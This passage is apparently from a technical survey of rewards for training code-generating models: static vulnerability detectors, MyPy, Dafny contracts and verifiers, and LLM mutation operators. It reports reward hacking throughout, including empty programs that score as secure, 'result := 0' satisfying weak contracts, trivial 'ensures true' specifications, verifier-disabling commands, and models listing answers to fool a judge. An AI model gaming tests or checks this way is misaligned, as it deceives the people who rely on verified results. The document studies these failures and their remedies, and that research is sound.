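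If another line replaced `query` with a fixed command before the database call, the function would be safe. The detector recognizes this by converting the program to static single assignment form, which gives every assignment its own variable, such as query₁ and query₂. Only query₂, the fixed command, would reach the database. The detector is less precise about function calls because it doesn't analyze each call separately. If a helper function processes user input in one place and fixed text in another, the detector treats both results as unsafe. Yao and colleagues found this precise enough for generated programs, which are usually short.

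The same method covers 18 categories from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalog of software weaknesses. It can also look for leaks by treating a secret, such as a password, as the source and a place where outsiders could read it as the sink.

The detector recognizes safety measures by rules of thumb and flags code when they don't establish that it is safe. Yao and colleagues put catching every flaw ahead of avoiding false alarms, partly to steer the model toward code that is easy to analyze. A function that first checks `guest` against a list of known names is safe from injection, but the detector might still flag it, just as a safe robot program could fail the check in Johnson's experiment.

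For maintainability, ReaL uses MyPy, a type checker for Python. MyPy reports type mismatches and missing type declarations, which Python doesn't require. In one example, a temperature converter declares its input `T` as a string and computes `(T * 9/5) + 32`. Python accepts `T * 9`, which repeats the string nine times, and fails only when it divides the result by 5. MyPy finds the error without running the function.

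### The reward

A program's quality score is 1 if the detector finds no defect and 0 otherwise. Its function score is the share of unit tests it passes. The reward combines them with a weight α between 0 and 1:

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

A program that does not run gets −1 instead. ReaL averages the two scores, which corresponds to α = ½ and gives these rewards:

| Program | Quality | Share of tests passed | Reward |
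|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, passes 6 of 10 tests | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Correct, with an injection flaw | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Returns nothing, fails every test | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Crashes | – | – | −1 |

The quality score is all-or-nothing, like Johnson's properties, so a program with one flaw gets the same 0 as a program with five. Programs can earn partial credit only on the tests. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) also gives partial credit for tests, because few generated programs pass all of them, and subtracts a penalty for findings by Bandit, a security analyzer for Python.

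### Why an empty program is clean

In early experiments, Yao and colleagues rewarded only quality, and the model learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments. The detector correctly found no defects in these programs, because it reports a defect when it finds a route from a source to a sink, and a program without statements has no routes. An empty program therefore scores 1 on every task, and no real attempt can score higher. Katz and Peled's protocols could similarly satisfy a property vacuously if no process ever tried to enter the critical section.

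The effect is strongest in the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters. After it was trained on the MyPy reward alone, 99.8% of its programs on one benchmark were clean, but only 4.4% worked.

Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, had the same problem with a different analyzer, Amazon's CodeGuru. Their model learned that a response without code always counts as "secure". They changed the rule so that only a response containing secure code earns the full reward of 1. A refusal without code still earns 0.8, because the model should refuse malicious requests. By itself, this rule favors refusing whenever the model's code has less than an 80% chance of passing. But the training also included ordinary programming problems and harmless security questions, where refusing earned nothing, and the trained model refused fewer harmless requests than before.

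Evaluations can have the same weakness. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025), a decoding constraint meant to prevent vulnerabilities led a model to write only an import and a function header, output that passes every security test.

ReaL's combined reward reduces the incentive to write a function that does nothing, but does not remove it. As the table shows, a function that returns nothing earns 0.5, the same as a working program with a flaw. If a real attempt at a hard problem has an even chance of crashing and would otherwise earn 0.8, its expected reward is only −0.1. Multiplying the two scores, as Johnson did, would give the empty function 0. The trained models still solved most of their tasks, so this remaining incentive apparently mattered little on problems they were able to solve.

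### What the combined reward achieved

Yao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model. SecCodePLT+ has 655 training and 164 test tasks covering many kinds of weakness, and SafeSQL has 339 and 85 tasks about database queries. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model to reproduce known safe solutions, and ran reinforcement learning with only one of the two scores. These are the results for the model with 7 billion parameters:

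| Training | SecCodePLT+: works | Clean | Both | SafeSQL: works | Clean | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Fine-tuning on safe solutions | 86.6% | 51.2% | 46.3% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 72.9% |
| Tests only | 78.0% | 34.8% | 28.7% | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Detector only | 34.1% | 83.5% | 28.7% | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| ReaL | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

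ReaL raised the share of programs that both worked and were clean from 11% to 62% on SecCodePLT+ and from 59% to 86% on SafeSQL. Most of the SafeSQL gain came from more programs working, since 88% of the model's programs were already clean before training.

Training on tests alone made SafeSQL programs less secure, cutting the clean share from 88% to 6%. The unit tests don't include attacks, so a query built from user input earns the same reward as a safe one. Yao and colleagues traced one SafeSQL task through the combined training of the smallest model. The model first learned to keep user input out of the command, and only later to require either of two price conditions rather than both. Unlike the correct logic, which depends on the task, the safe form is the same in every query.

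Fine-tuning produced more working programs than ReaL on SecCodePLT+, 87% against 76%. For the smallest model, it also had the higher joint score there, with 75 of 164 programs against 65. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the small model's limited capacity, since reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. Fine-tuning requires a safe solution for every task, while ReaL needs only unit tests and the detector.

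Oddly, the three sizes of fine-tuned model produced 83, 83 and 84 clean programs out of 164, although they had learned from solutions that were supposed to be safe. If the detector also rejects about half of the reference solutions, fine-tuning could not have scored much higher on quality, and part of ReaL's lead comes from fitting the detector better. Running the detector on the reference solutions would settle this.

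On APPS+, a set of algorithmic problems on which MyPy graded code quality, the joint share rose from 11% to 62%, compared with 47% for fine-tuning. The model solved 66.7% of the problems, the same share as after training on tests alone, so here the quality reward did not reduce correctness. But the grade may overstate how much easier the code is to maintain, because declaring every value as `Any`, a type that accepts everything, fills in the missing declarations without giving a later reader any information.

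### Grading with the training detector

The same detector supplied the training reward and graded the result, so the security score could rise either because the model wrote fewer vulnerabilities or because it wrote ones that the detector misses. The function scores don't have this problem, because they come from running the programs.

One of ReaL's experiments shows the difficulty. Yao and colleagues trained a second set of models with security tests in place of the detector. On SecCodePLT+, the detector found no vulnerabilities in 47% of the programs written by the 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, against 83% for the one trained with the detector as reward. They conclude that program analysis gives the better signal, but this comparison favors the model that was trained on the detector's output. Their stronger evidence is that this model also passed more unit tests, 76% against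 63%.

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, measured how much such grading can exaggerate. Their system, which involved no training, ran an analyzer after every line a model wrote. When the analyzer raised an alert, the system deleted the flagged code and added the alert to the prompt. They then graded the programs with analyzers and again with an independent language-model judge, whose verdicts they had compared with those of human experts.

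With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on the RiskyPy benchmark, the share of working programs without analyzer alerts rose from 10.0% to 57.1%. The share that worked and were secure according to the judge rose from 52.5% to 64.4%, a gain of 11.9 percentage points, or about a quarter of the 47.1-point gain measured by the analyzers. Across all models and analyzer-guided methods on this benchmark, the improvement was significant in all 12 comparisons by the analyzers' measure and in two by the judge's.

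Fine-tuned models have shown a similar gap. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, re-examined three earlier methods and found that static analyzers overstated security by a factor of 7 to 21, and that 37% to 60% of the "secure" programs did not work. The factors are this high partly because the standard was strict. A program counted as secure and working only if it passed two analyzers, a language model's check and the tests. The share of programs that did not work doesn't depend on that standard.

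### An independent test of a similar model

The closest outside check on reinforcement learning with an analyzer concerns PurpCode. Liu and colleagues first taught their model security rules and then trained it with CodeGuru's verdicts, along with tests on ordinary programming problems. These are their own results for the version with 14 billion parameters, before and after the whole training:

| Benchmark | How it judges a program | Before | After |
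|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | CodeGuru, the training analyzer | 64.9% | 76.6% |
| CodeLMSec | CodeQL, a different analyzer | 39.6% | 98.4% |
| CWEval, Python tasks | Running the program, plus CodeQL | 48.0% | 52.0% |

The improvement also appeared with an analyzer that was not used in the reward, but barely on CWEval, the benchmark that also ran the programs. The percentages suggest that CWEval had 25 tasks, so the gain there would be a single program. Switching analyzers is therefore a weak test of independence. Lunghi and colleagues note that the two analyzers in their study share rules for the most common patterns, such as running text as code with `eval`, and their alert rates rose and fell together.

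The choice of benchmark matters a great deal. SafeCoder, a fine-tuned model in the same comparison, scored 97.9% on CodeLMSec but 20.0% on CWEval. Its success rate on ordinary programming problems also fell from 79.9% to 48.8%.

In *SoK*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) then tested the trained PurpCode model with attacks. They used all 119 CWEval tasks, which cover five languages, and 392 BaxBench tasks, in which a model has to build a whole web application.

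| | CWEval: base | CWEval: PurpCode | BaxBench: base | BaxBench: PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 68.9% | 51.3% | 12.8% | 9.9% |
| Works and is secure | 41.2% | 30.3% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| Secure, among those that work | 59.8% | 59.0% | 30.0% | 46.2% |

On CWEval, PurpCode produced fewer working programs than the base model, and those programs were no more secure. On BaxBench, the number of working and secure applications rose from 15 to 18, although Patir and colleagues describe a loss on both benchmarks in their text. A difference of three applications is too small to establish a gain or a loss.

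This comparison is somewhat unfair to PurpCode. Liu and colleagues trained it on security in Python, but four of CWEval's five languages are not Python. They started from a variant of Qwen2.5-14B, while Patir and colleagues used the ordinary version as the baseline. The comparison also covers only one model, with one program per task. Even so, the result is far from the near-perfect score on CodeLMSec. Exploit-based tests of ReaL's models would show whether the tests in ReaL's reward protected them from a similar loss of function.

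### How often analyzers are wrong about generated code

An analyzer's precision is the share of flagged programs that are insecure, so low precision means many false alarms. Its recall is the share of insecure programs that it flags, so low recall means many misses.

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, had people review 1,080 programs by GPT-4o, and the reviewers found 39% of them vulnerable. Semgrep, an analyzer that matches patterns in code, flagged a similar share, 40%, but many of the programs it flagged were not vulnerable, and it missed nearly half of those that were.

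| Programs | How the study decided what was insecure | Analyzer | Share insecure | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 1,080 programs | Human review | CodeQL | 39% | 67% | 34% |
| GPT-4o, 1,080 programs | Human review | Semgrep | 39% | 52% | 54% |
| SecEvalPlus, three models | Security tests | Semgrep and Bandit | 62–87% | 75–83% | 4–6% |
| BaxBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Attacks on the running server | Semgrep and Bandit | 41% | 39% | 32% |
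| RiskyPy, three models | Language-model judge | Semgrep and Bandit | 46–58% | 48–61% | 80–94% |

The last three rows come from Lunghi and colleagues and cover only programs that worked. Precision is informative only when compared with the share of all programs that are insecure. On BaxBench, 39% of the flagged applications were vulnerable, compared with 41% of all working applications, so an alert did not make an application more likely to be vulnerable. Recall is high on RiskyPy because the benchmark includes only tasks on which an analyzer had flagged a model's solution. The analyzers also flagged most of the secure programs there.

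Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. When two experienced engineers labeled 50 RiskyPy programs for Lunghi and colleagues, they agreed on only 33. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers agreed far more often, probably because they looked only for the one weakness that each task targeted. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) reports higher precision, with a manual audit confirming 82% of CodeQL's alerts and 74% of Semgrep's. But an audit of alerts can't measure recall, because nobody checks the programs without an alert.

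Much of the variation in recall comes from the kind of flaw. *SPLASH* (2026) explains that rules are good at finding dangerous code that is present, such as a database command built from user input. Often the flaw is a missing check, such as when a page doesn't verify that the visitor is allowed to see it, and the rules have no pattern to match. SQL injection is therefore a favorable case for ReaL, and ReaL's results on SafeSQL are weak evidence of how well it would work on missing checks.

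### What the errors teach the model

An analyzer's misses do more harm in training than in a one-time inspection, because training changes the programs it checks. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, 39 of them vulnerable, and the analyzer has CodeQL's recall of 34%. It flags about 13 of the vulnerable programs, and the other 26 earn the full quality score. Suppose training then removes everything the analyzer flags. The model still writes 26 vulnerable programs if the 13 became secure, and all 39 if the 13 only took on a form the analyzer misses. The score is perfect in both cases. ReaL's detector may miss far fewer flaws in its 18 categories, but ReaL's score of 100% on SafeSQL has the same limitation.

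False alarms can teach a model to break working programs. BaxBench requires each server to accept connections from any network address so that the tests can reach it, but one Semgrep rule flags this setting. In Lunghi and colleagues' experiment, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first. This made the server unreachable, which lowered the number of successful attacks without making the code safer. A reward like ReaL's would not reliably prevent this, because with equal weights, the flagged server that passes every test earns 0.5, and so does the unreachable one if it starts without an error.

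Counting the quality score only when a program passes its tests would fix this case. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) uses a weaker condition and runs the analyzer Pylint only on programs that parse, because Pylint's findings are otherwise unreliable. Patir and colleagues recommend rewarding a program only if it passes both the functional tests and security tests that carry out actual attacks, though they acknowledge that such security tests are resource-intensive for whole applications. Analyzers take far less time, especially in batches. Liu and colleagues found it too slow to start CodeGuru separately for each program, but they could check thousands in under a minute by submitting many together as one project.

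*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) replaces the analyzer with a language model trained to find vulnerabilities. For each program, this model works out what the code does, lists the weaknesses that could occur in it, and examines them one by one. It could notice a missing check that no analyzer rule covers. But training can exploit this model too. *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* warned in 2023 that a model learning to write code can easily fool a language model that judges it. Formal verification is harder to fool, though a program can satisfy a weak specification and still be vulnerable.

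## The Dafny verifier as a training reward

If the specification is right, a verifier used as a training reward can check whether a program does the whole task, unlike a vulnerability detector. Most of the experiments below use Dafny, a programming language in which the formal specification is part of the code. K. Rustan M. Leino presented it in 2010.

### A method and its contract

A Dafny method can have preconditions, which follow the word `requires`, and postconditions, which follow `ensures`. Together they form its contract. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT, introduces the language with a method that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. With other variable names, it looks like this:

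```
method SumTo(n: nat) returns (total: nat)
  ensures total == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  total := 0;
  var k := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant k <= n
    invariant total == k * (k + 1) / 2
  {
    k := k + 1;
    total := total + k;
  }
}
```

Dafny turns the method into proof obligations, logical formulas that must all hold, and passes them to an SMT solver. The solver must prove that both invariants hold before the loop starts, that every pass preserves them, and that they imply the postcondition when the loop ends. At that point k is at most n but no longer below n, so k equals n and the second invariant becomes the postcondition. The solver must also prove that the loop terminates.

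Without the second invariant, Dafny would reject the method even though its code is correct, because the solver can assume only the loop's invariants and that its condition is false once the loop ends. A rejection can therefore mean that the code is wrong or that the proof needs more annotations. An acceptance reliably shows that the code meets its contract, but not that the contract is adequate.

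### The first training run

Tan trained the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on programming problems from the APPS collection, using 618 for training and 265 for validation. Each prompt contained the problem in English, a Dafny contract, sometimes a few helper functions, and a method with an empty body for the model to fill.

A program received a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but Dafny could not prove it correct, and 0 otherwise. Before giving either reward, the system checked for tampering by comparing the preconditions and postconditions with the originals and rejecting commands that switch off the proof. One such command, `{:verify false}`, tells Dafny to skip verifying a piece of code. Another, `assume false`, makes the solver accept a contradiction, from which it can prove anything.

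For each problem, the model wrote eight programs, and training reinforced the above-average ones. The system called the verifier about 200,000 times during the run. The mean reward on the validation problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581 after 430 training steps. By step 500 it had fallen to 0.539, while the reward on the training problems had risen to 0.752, a sign of overfitting.

Tan's abstract gives the rise as 2.2% to 58.1%, but these figures are mean rewards, not shares of verified programs. A mean of 0.581 means that between 53.4% of programs (if all the others build) and 58.1% (if none of the others do) were verified. The uncertainty matters more for the untrained model, because a mean of 0.022 is possible without a single verified program.

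### What the model had learned

Tan then read the programs the model had written for five of the validation problems at each checkpoint. Over the run they became short and hardly changed between checkpoints, which is odd for solutions to five different problems.

One problem, "Cowbell Packing", asked for the answer to a packing puzzle, but its contract required only that the result be at least 0. The model wrote `result := 0`, and Dafny correctly verified that this met the contract.

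In another problem, the method had to compute the remaining area of a farm. The postcondition required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, and the prompt defined this helper as `a * b - a - b + 1`. The model called the helper and returned its value. Elsewhere, a helper predicate (a function that returns true or false) described the wanted behaviour so fully that a program only had to branch on it.

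Tan calls both cases specification hacking, though they do different amounts of harm. The cowbell program is wrong, while the farm program gives the right area if the helper's formula is right, and a programmer might have written the same line. The farm program is harmful in training because the model is fully rewarded for copying an answer out of the prompt, and copying will not help with a contract that describes a result without computing it.

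The checks against tampering could not have caught either program, because neither changed the contract. The contracts were already weak or leaky when the model received them.

The 0.1 reward for code that builds also had a side effect. Tan found that the model drifted toward stock templates that always build but never verify. If an honest attempt at a hard problem verifies one time in twenty and builds without verifying nine times in twenty, its expected reward is 0.05 + 0.045 = 0.095, less than the 0.1 a template earns. Models trained only on a static analyzer's verdicts drifted toward empty programs in much the same way.

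Five logged problems out of 265 show that these things happened, but not how much of the 0.581 came from them.

### Filtering the problems

For the next run, Tan started from all 2,334 Dafny problems in the Vericoding benchmark, which had also supplied the first set. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each problem from 0 to 3 on how faithfully the contract matched the English description, how much of the solution the contract gave away, and how hard the problem was. Tan dropped problems that were trivial, had unfaithful contracts, or gave away more than a little of the solution, which left 1,149. Only 196 of the 677 APPS problems remained.

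Weak contracts may also inflate published scores. For example, in the benchmark's own evaluation, GPT-5 mini wrote verified programs for 71.6% of the unfiltered APPS problems within five attempts, but nobody has reported how many of those programs would still count under better contracts.

On the filtered problems, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model had a mean reward of 0.003. Training raised it to 0.247 at step 120, but it fell to 0.097 by step 150. The reward on the training problems also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting was not the cause this time. A model would get a mean close to 0.097 if all its programs built and none verified. It would also get that mean if 9.7% of its programs verified and the rest didn't build, so the mean alone is not enough to tell which happened.

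The drop from 0.581 to 0.247 does not measure the amount of hacking, because the second run also drew on other sources and asked for the answer in a different format. But it fits Tan's explanation of why cleaner problems are harder to learn from. Training compares the eight programs for one problem with each other, so the model learns nothing when all eight earn the same reward. If each program has a 50% chance of verifying, 99% of the groups contain both successes and failures, but if the chance is 1%, only 8% do. In the other groups, the only difference that can affect the reward is whether a program builds, so the 0.1 for building becomes most of what the model learns from.

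### Four attempts and the verifier's messages

When a proof fails, Dafny reports which obligation it could not prove and where. In Tan's last training run, the model had up to four attempts at each problem, and before every retry it received the original problem, its latest failed program and Dafny's messages about that program. A success earned a reward of 1 on the first attempt, 0.75 on the second, about 0.56 on the third and 0.42 on the fourth. Changing the contract or switching off the proof now carried a penalty of 0.5.

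Tan summarizes the outcome as a rise in the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%, but acknowledges that this is not a clean comparison. The first figure is the final mean reward of the 7-billion-parameter model with a single attempt, while the second is the share of problems that a 30-billion-parameter model verified within four attempts. The larger model verified 5.4% within four attempts before training, so the rise from 5.4% to 31.1% is the better measure of the effect of training.

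Training with the verifier as a reward did not work by teaching the model to repair failed programs. Of the 320 validation episodes Tan logged, 90 ended with a verified program, 87 of them on the first attempt. The first attempt failed in 233 episodes, and the model recovered in three of them. In the training logs, it recovered in 14 of 558 such episodes, and in more than half of the 558 it fell back on empty or nearly empty code.

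One of the rare repairs concerned a method that finds the largest element of an array. The invariant in the first attempt was too weak to prove the postcondition. The fourth attempt stated separately that the current maximum occurs in the part of the array examined so far and that no element there exceeds it, which let the solver complete the proof.

The model mostly learned to write better first drafts. During training, the share of its outputs on validation problems that did not follow the required answer format fell from about 70% to between 1% and 2%, and the share that built rose from roughly 5% to 67%. Its failure to repair programs may be due more to the model itself and its 919 training problems than to verifier feedback, since stronger models do benefit a lot from such feedback, as the Rust translations by Claude Opus 4.8 showed.

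### Partial credit for a partial proof

The 0.1 for building distinguishes failed programs only crudely. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases a finer score on the proof obligations, which it sorts into five kinds: postconditions, preconditions of called methods, safety (such as array bounds), loop invariants and termination. The score is a weighted average of the shares of required obligations that the program meets in each kind. When the model has to write both code and proof, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety 0.5 each, and loop invariants and termination 0.25 each.

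The required obligations are counted before the model starts. Otherwise the model could add easy ones, such as the loop invariant `true`, and get credit for proving them.

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Fully verified, contract unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, contract unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| Verified, but with a changed contract | −1 to 0 |
| No submission at all | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it should have proved | −2 or less |

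The idea resembles Katz and Peled's graded properties, and like those grades it can reward a program that is far from correct. One of the paper's examples is a method that returns the position of x in an array, or the array's length if x is absent. Its contract has three postconditions: the result lies between 0 and the length, the element at that position is x unless the result equals the length, and x does not occur earlier. A one-line method that always returns the length meets the first two without reading any element, and scores 0.67 if only the postconditions count. A correct method scores 3 because of the large bonus for a complete proof, which makes further improvement worthwhile.

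When the model wrote both code and proof, the share that passed verification rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on DafnyBench programs it had not seen in training. The same training with a pass-or-fail reward reached 71.0%, which is good evidence for the graded score. The 93.5% includes revisions to every submission by a second model, which Ma and colleagues trained only to write proof annotations. Without the second model, the figure was 88.7%.

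They also tested changes to real Python projects, where the model had to produce an ordinary patch and a verified model of the changed behaviour. The share of patches that passed the projects' own hidden tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. This result deserves more weight than the proof rates because the tests do not depend on the specification.

The audit in this system guarantees that the model returns the contract unchanged, but if the contract had required only a non-negative number of cowbells, `result := 0` would have earned the top score.

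### Rewarding a stronger contract

When there are thousands of training problems, a language model usually writes the contracts. In *Re:Form* (2025), the Veri-Code Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory trained models only on this task. The models were given finished Dafny code and had to add the contract and the proof annotations.

Dafny can prove that code meets the postcondition `ensures true` whatever the code does, so a reward for contracts that Dafny could verify was easy to exploit. The model left out every clause it might fail to prove and wrote trivial contracts. As training went on, the share of verified outputs rose while the quality of the contracts fell.

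The team therefore added a reward for contracts at least as strong as a reference contract, and Dafny itself makes the comparison with two proofs:

1. Every input that the reference precondition allows, the new precondition allows too.
2. For those inputs, the new postcondition implies the reference postcondition.

The first proof stops a model from excluding difficult inputs, and the second stops it from weakening the postcondition. An impossible postcondition such as `ensures false` would pass the second proof because it implies everything, but the ordinary verification would fail because the code would have to satisfy that postcondition on some input.

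With this reward, the 14-billion-parameter model verified 14.0% of the programs in DafnyComp, a benchmark of composed programs unlike its training data, up from 8.3% before reinforcement learning. Claude, which had written the reference contracts, verified 2.7%. The share of the trained model's contracts that were at least as strong as the reference rose by 63.8% in relative terms.

A weak contract can still receive the full reward if the reference contract is weak. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `findItem`, a method that reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference contract requires only that a matching item exists if the method returns true, so a method that always returns false would satisfy it. A model trained with a reward in the style of *Re:Form* added the requirement that the method return true if the first item matches.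 This contract is stronger than the reference and so received the full reward, but it still lets the method return false when only the second item matches.

### Counting the wrong answers that a contract rules out

Huang and colleagues test contracts against wrong outputs instead of the reference. They run the finished code on some inputs, record the true outputs, and have a language model propose plausible false ones. A good contract rejects the false outputs. Their example is a method that returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. A weak contract for this method requires a non-empty array and guarantees a result no smaller than any element. A stronger one drops the precondition and adds that the result for a non-empty array must be one of its elements.

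| Input | True output | False output | Weak contract | Stronger contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| [ ] | −1 | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

The reward has four stages. The model earns 0.05 if its output contains Dafny code, another 0.15 if the code compiles, another 0.30 if it verifies, and up to 0.50 more in proportion to the false outputs it rejects. If both contracts verify, the weaker one earns 0.625 and the stronger one 0.875, so adding the missing clause about empty arrays still increases the reward.

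Contracts such as `ensures true` get no reward. Under the plain formula they would get 0.50, more than the 0.20 for a meaningful contract that compiles but that Dafny can't prove, so the model might learn to write them.

The table compares three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 232 programs adapted from DafnyComp, with eight attempts at each program:

| Training | Verified | False outputs rejected | At least as strong as the reference |
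|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 11.2% | 21.4% | 6.5% |
| With a reference-based reward | 14.2% | 20.0% | 7.8% |
| With the false-output reward | 16.8% | 27.0% | 9.1% |

Each reward raised the share of verified programs, but only the false-output reward made the contracts tighter by its own measure. The last column is stronger evidence, since the false-output reward does better there even by the other reward's criterion. However, all the figures are low, and the gains are only a few programs.

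Huang and colleagues also trained a smaller model without the verification stage. Its contracts rejected more false outputs than those of any other version, but Dafny verified fewer of them than before reinforcement learning. A contract can reject all false outputs simply by rejecting every output, including the true ones.

Even with all four stages, the score depends on only about 12 false outputs per program. For example, a contract for the largest-number method could require the result to be −1 for an empty array and otherwise an element of the array no smaller than the *last* element. The method satisfies this contract, which rejects all four false outputs in the table. But the contract would let a different method return 3 for [5, 3].

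*POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) measured how often this happens with a related score, the number of altered versions of a program that a postcondition rules out. The benchmark alters programs in two ways, by fixed rules and with a language model. In each of two settings, about a fifth of the postconditions that looked complete against one kind of alteration were incomplete against the other.

The false outputs are also false only in that they differ from what the code returns. If the code has a bug, a contract that describes the buggy behavior exactly gets the full score.

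### Proving that the contract fits the code

*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) uses neither a reference nor a list. Its equivalence score requires Dafny to prove that the code meets its contract and that the contract allows only what the code does. For the second proof, Dafny takes an arbitrary value that satisfies the contract and has to prove that it equals the method's output.

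Suppose a method returns the larger of a and b, but its contract requires only that the result be at least a. For a = 1 and b = 2, the method returns 2, but the contract also allows 1, so the proof fails and the pair gets no credit. The proof covers all inputs, unlike a list of wrong answers.

Many contracts that people had treated as correct fail this test. In the benchmarks, 76% pass in DafnySynthesis, 61% in CloverBench and 43% in DafnyBench. This also affects the 93.5% that Ma and colleagues report, because they took their contracts from DafnyBench. Their model proved what the contracts required, but for many of the programs the contracts may have required less than the original code does.

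An adequate contract can also fail the test, though. Zeng and colleagues list as faulty a contract for a method that swaps the first and last elements of an array, because it doesn't guarantee that the array keeps its length. But an array in Dafny can't change its length, so the contract was probably adequate and the test failed to detect this. *DafnyCert* (2026) adds a second procedure that certifies weakness, which separates weak contracts from strong ones that the verifier fails to prove.

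*VeriEquivBench* contains 2,389 problems in English, and the model has to write both the code and the contract. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 76% of CloverBench but none of the new problems in the test. GPT-5 had the highest share of matching code and contracts, at 2.65%, but many of these pairs solved a simplified version of the problem.

The score can't prevent this, because it compares the model's code with the model's own contract. For the cowbell problem, the code `result := 0` matches the contract `ensures result == 0`. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a second step: a language model translates the contract back into English so that the user can check whether it matches what they wanted. In their experiments, Claude stood in for the user. The specification thus again depends on a reader's judgment, which a model in training could learn to exploit.

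### Lists in place of rules

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found the same weakness in a task about logical rules. The model reads descriptions of some trains, including which ones go east, and must state a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The judge works like a test suite. It runs the rule on the given trains and accepts it if every train gets the right direction, even if the rule is not general.

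Some models just listed the answers (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on). GPT-5 sometimes wrote what looked like a rule but named individual cars, so it too applied only to the trains in the prompt.

Helff and colleagues detected these shortcuts by renaming the trains and cars and rerunning the same answer, which breaks a list of names but not a rule about red cars. Among 1,000 problems, they counted 368 shortcuts by GPT-5 nano, 83 by GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning effort and 4 by GPT-5. At low effort, GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts. Neither did GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or the Ministral models, which, as far as outsiders know, were not trained with reinforcement learning against automatic judges. Most shortcuts occurred on the harder half of the problems.

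That comparison can't isolate the cause, since the models differ in many other ways and OpenAI does not publish its training methods. Helff and colleagues came closer with a controlled experiment, training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that differed only in the judge. One judge checked the original trains, and the other checked renamed ones. In the copy trained with the original trains, the scores on the original and renamed trains began to diverge after about 250 steps. By step 500, the score on the original trains was about 3.5 points higher on a 10-point scale. In the copy trained with the renamed trains, the gap stayed near zero.

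The experiment covers one small model and one kind of puzzle. The remedy also depends on the names in the puzzle having no meaning, so that changing them does not change the task. A contract that requires only a non-negative number cannot be tested this way, so its author has to notice what is missing.

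## Language models as mutation operators with a verifier in the loop

The Dafny experiments used the verifier's verdicts to update the model's parameters over hundreds of training steps. An evolutionary search can use the same verdicts without any training. It keeps a population of programs, as Montana's and Castle's systems did, but a language model writes the child programs.

### How a model mutates a program

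Classical mutation ignores why a program failed. A system with a language model instead prompts the model with the parent program, the task and often the checker's messages, and asks for a changed version. For crossover, the prompt contains two parents. Suppose a verifier has reported that the divisor in `total / n` may be zero. Random mutation might need thousands of attempts to produce a guard, while a model given the report can write one immediately. The model can also add the precondition n > 0, which makes the verifier accept the division without any change to the code.

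*Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) traces the use of language models as mutation operators to Lehman and colleagues. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve later used this method to discover new algorithms. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) points out that these systems score programs by running them, so a high fitness score does not prove that the code is correct.

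Mutations written by language models also tend to be repetitive. Gurkan and colleagues had models mutate small typed programs 300 times in a row, with no selection. In 87% of 150 such chains, the programs had fewer than 20 different structures, ignoring changes such as "left" to "right". Classical subtree mutation produced about 143 structures per chain. The number depended heavily on the prompt, averaging 1.7 when it asked for "a small mutation" and 140 when it asked for "exploratory modifications". It also depended on the model, with GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reaching up to 225. The experiment used one tiny language, so it may exaggerate the problem for ordinary code.

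### AutoICE: evolving C code with its annotations

*AutoICE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) evolves C functions together with their formal specifications, starting from a request in English. The specifications are comments in ACSL, a language whose `requires`, `ensures` and loop invariants are much like Dafny's. Frama-C, a platform for analyzing C, evaluates each candidate in two steps. Its front end checks that the code and annotations are well formed. Its proof plugin, WP, then derives proof obligations and passes them to automatic provers. A candidate earns one point for each step it passes, so its fitness is 0, 1 or 2.

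The search works as follows:

1. The model creates five programs, writing the C code in one call and the annotations in another. Some prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning and others ask the model to consider the general principle first, so that the programs differ.
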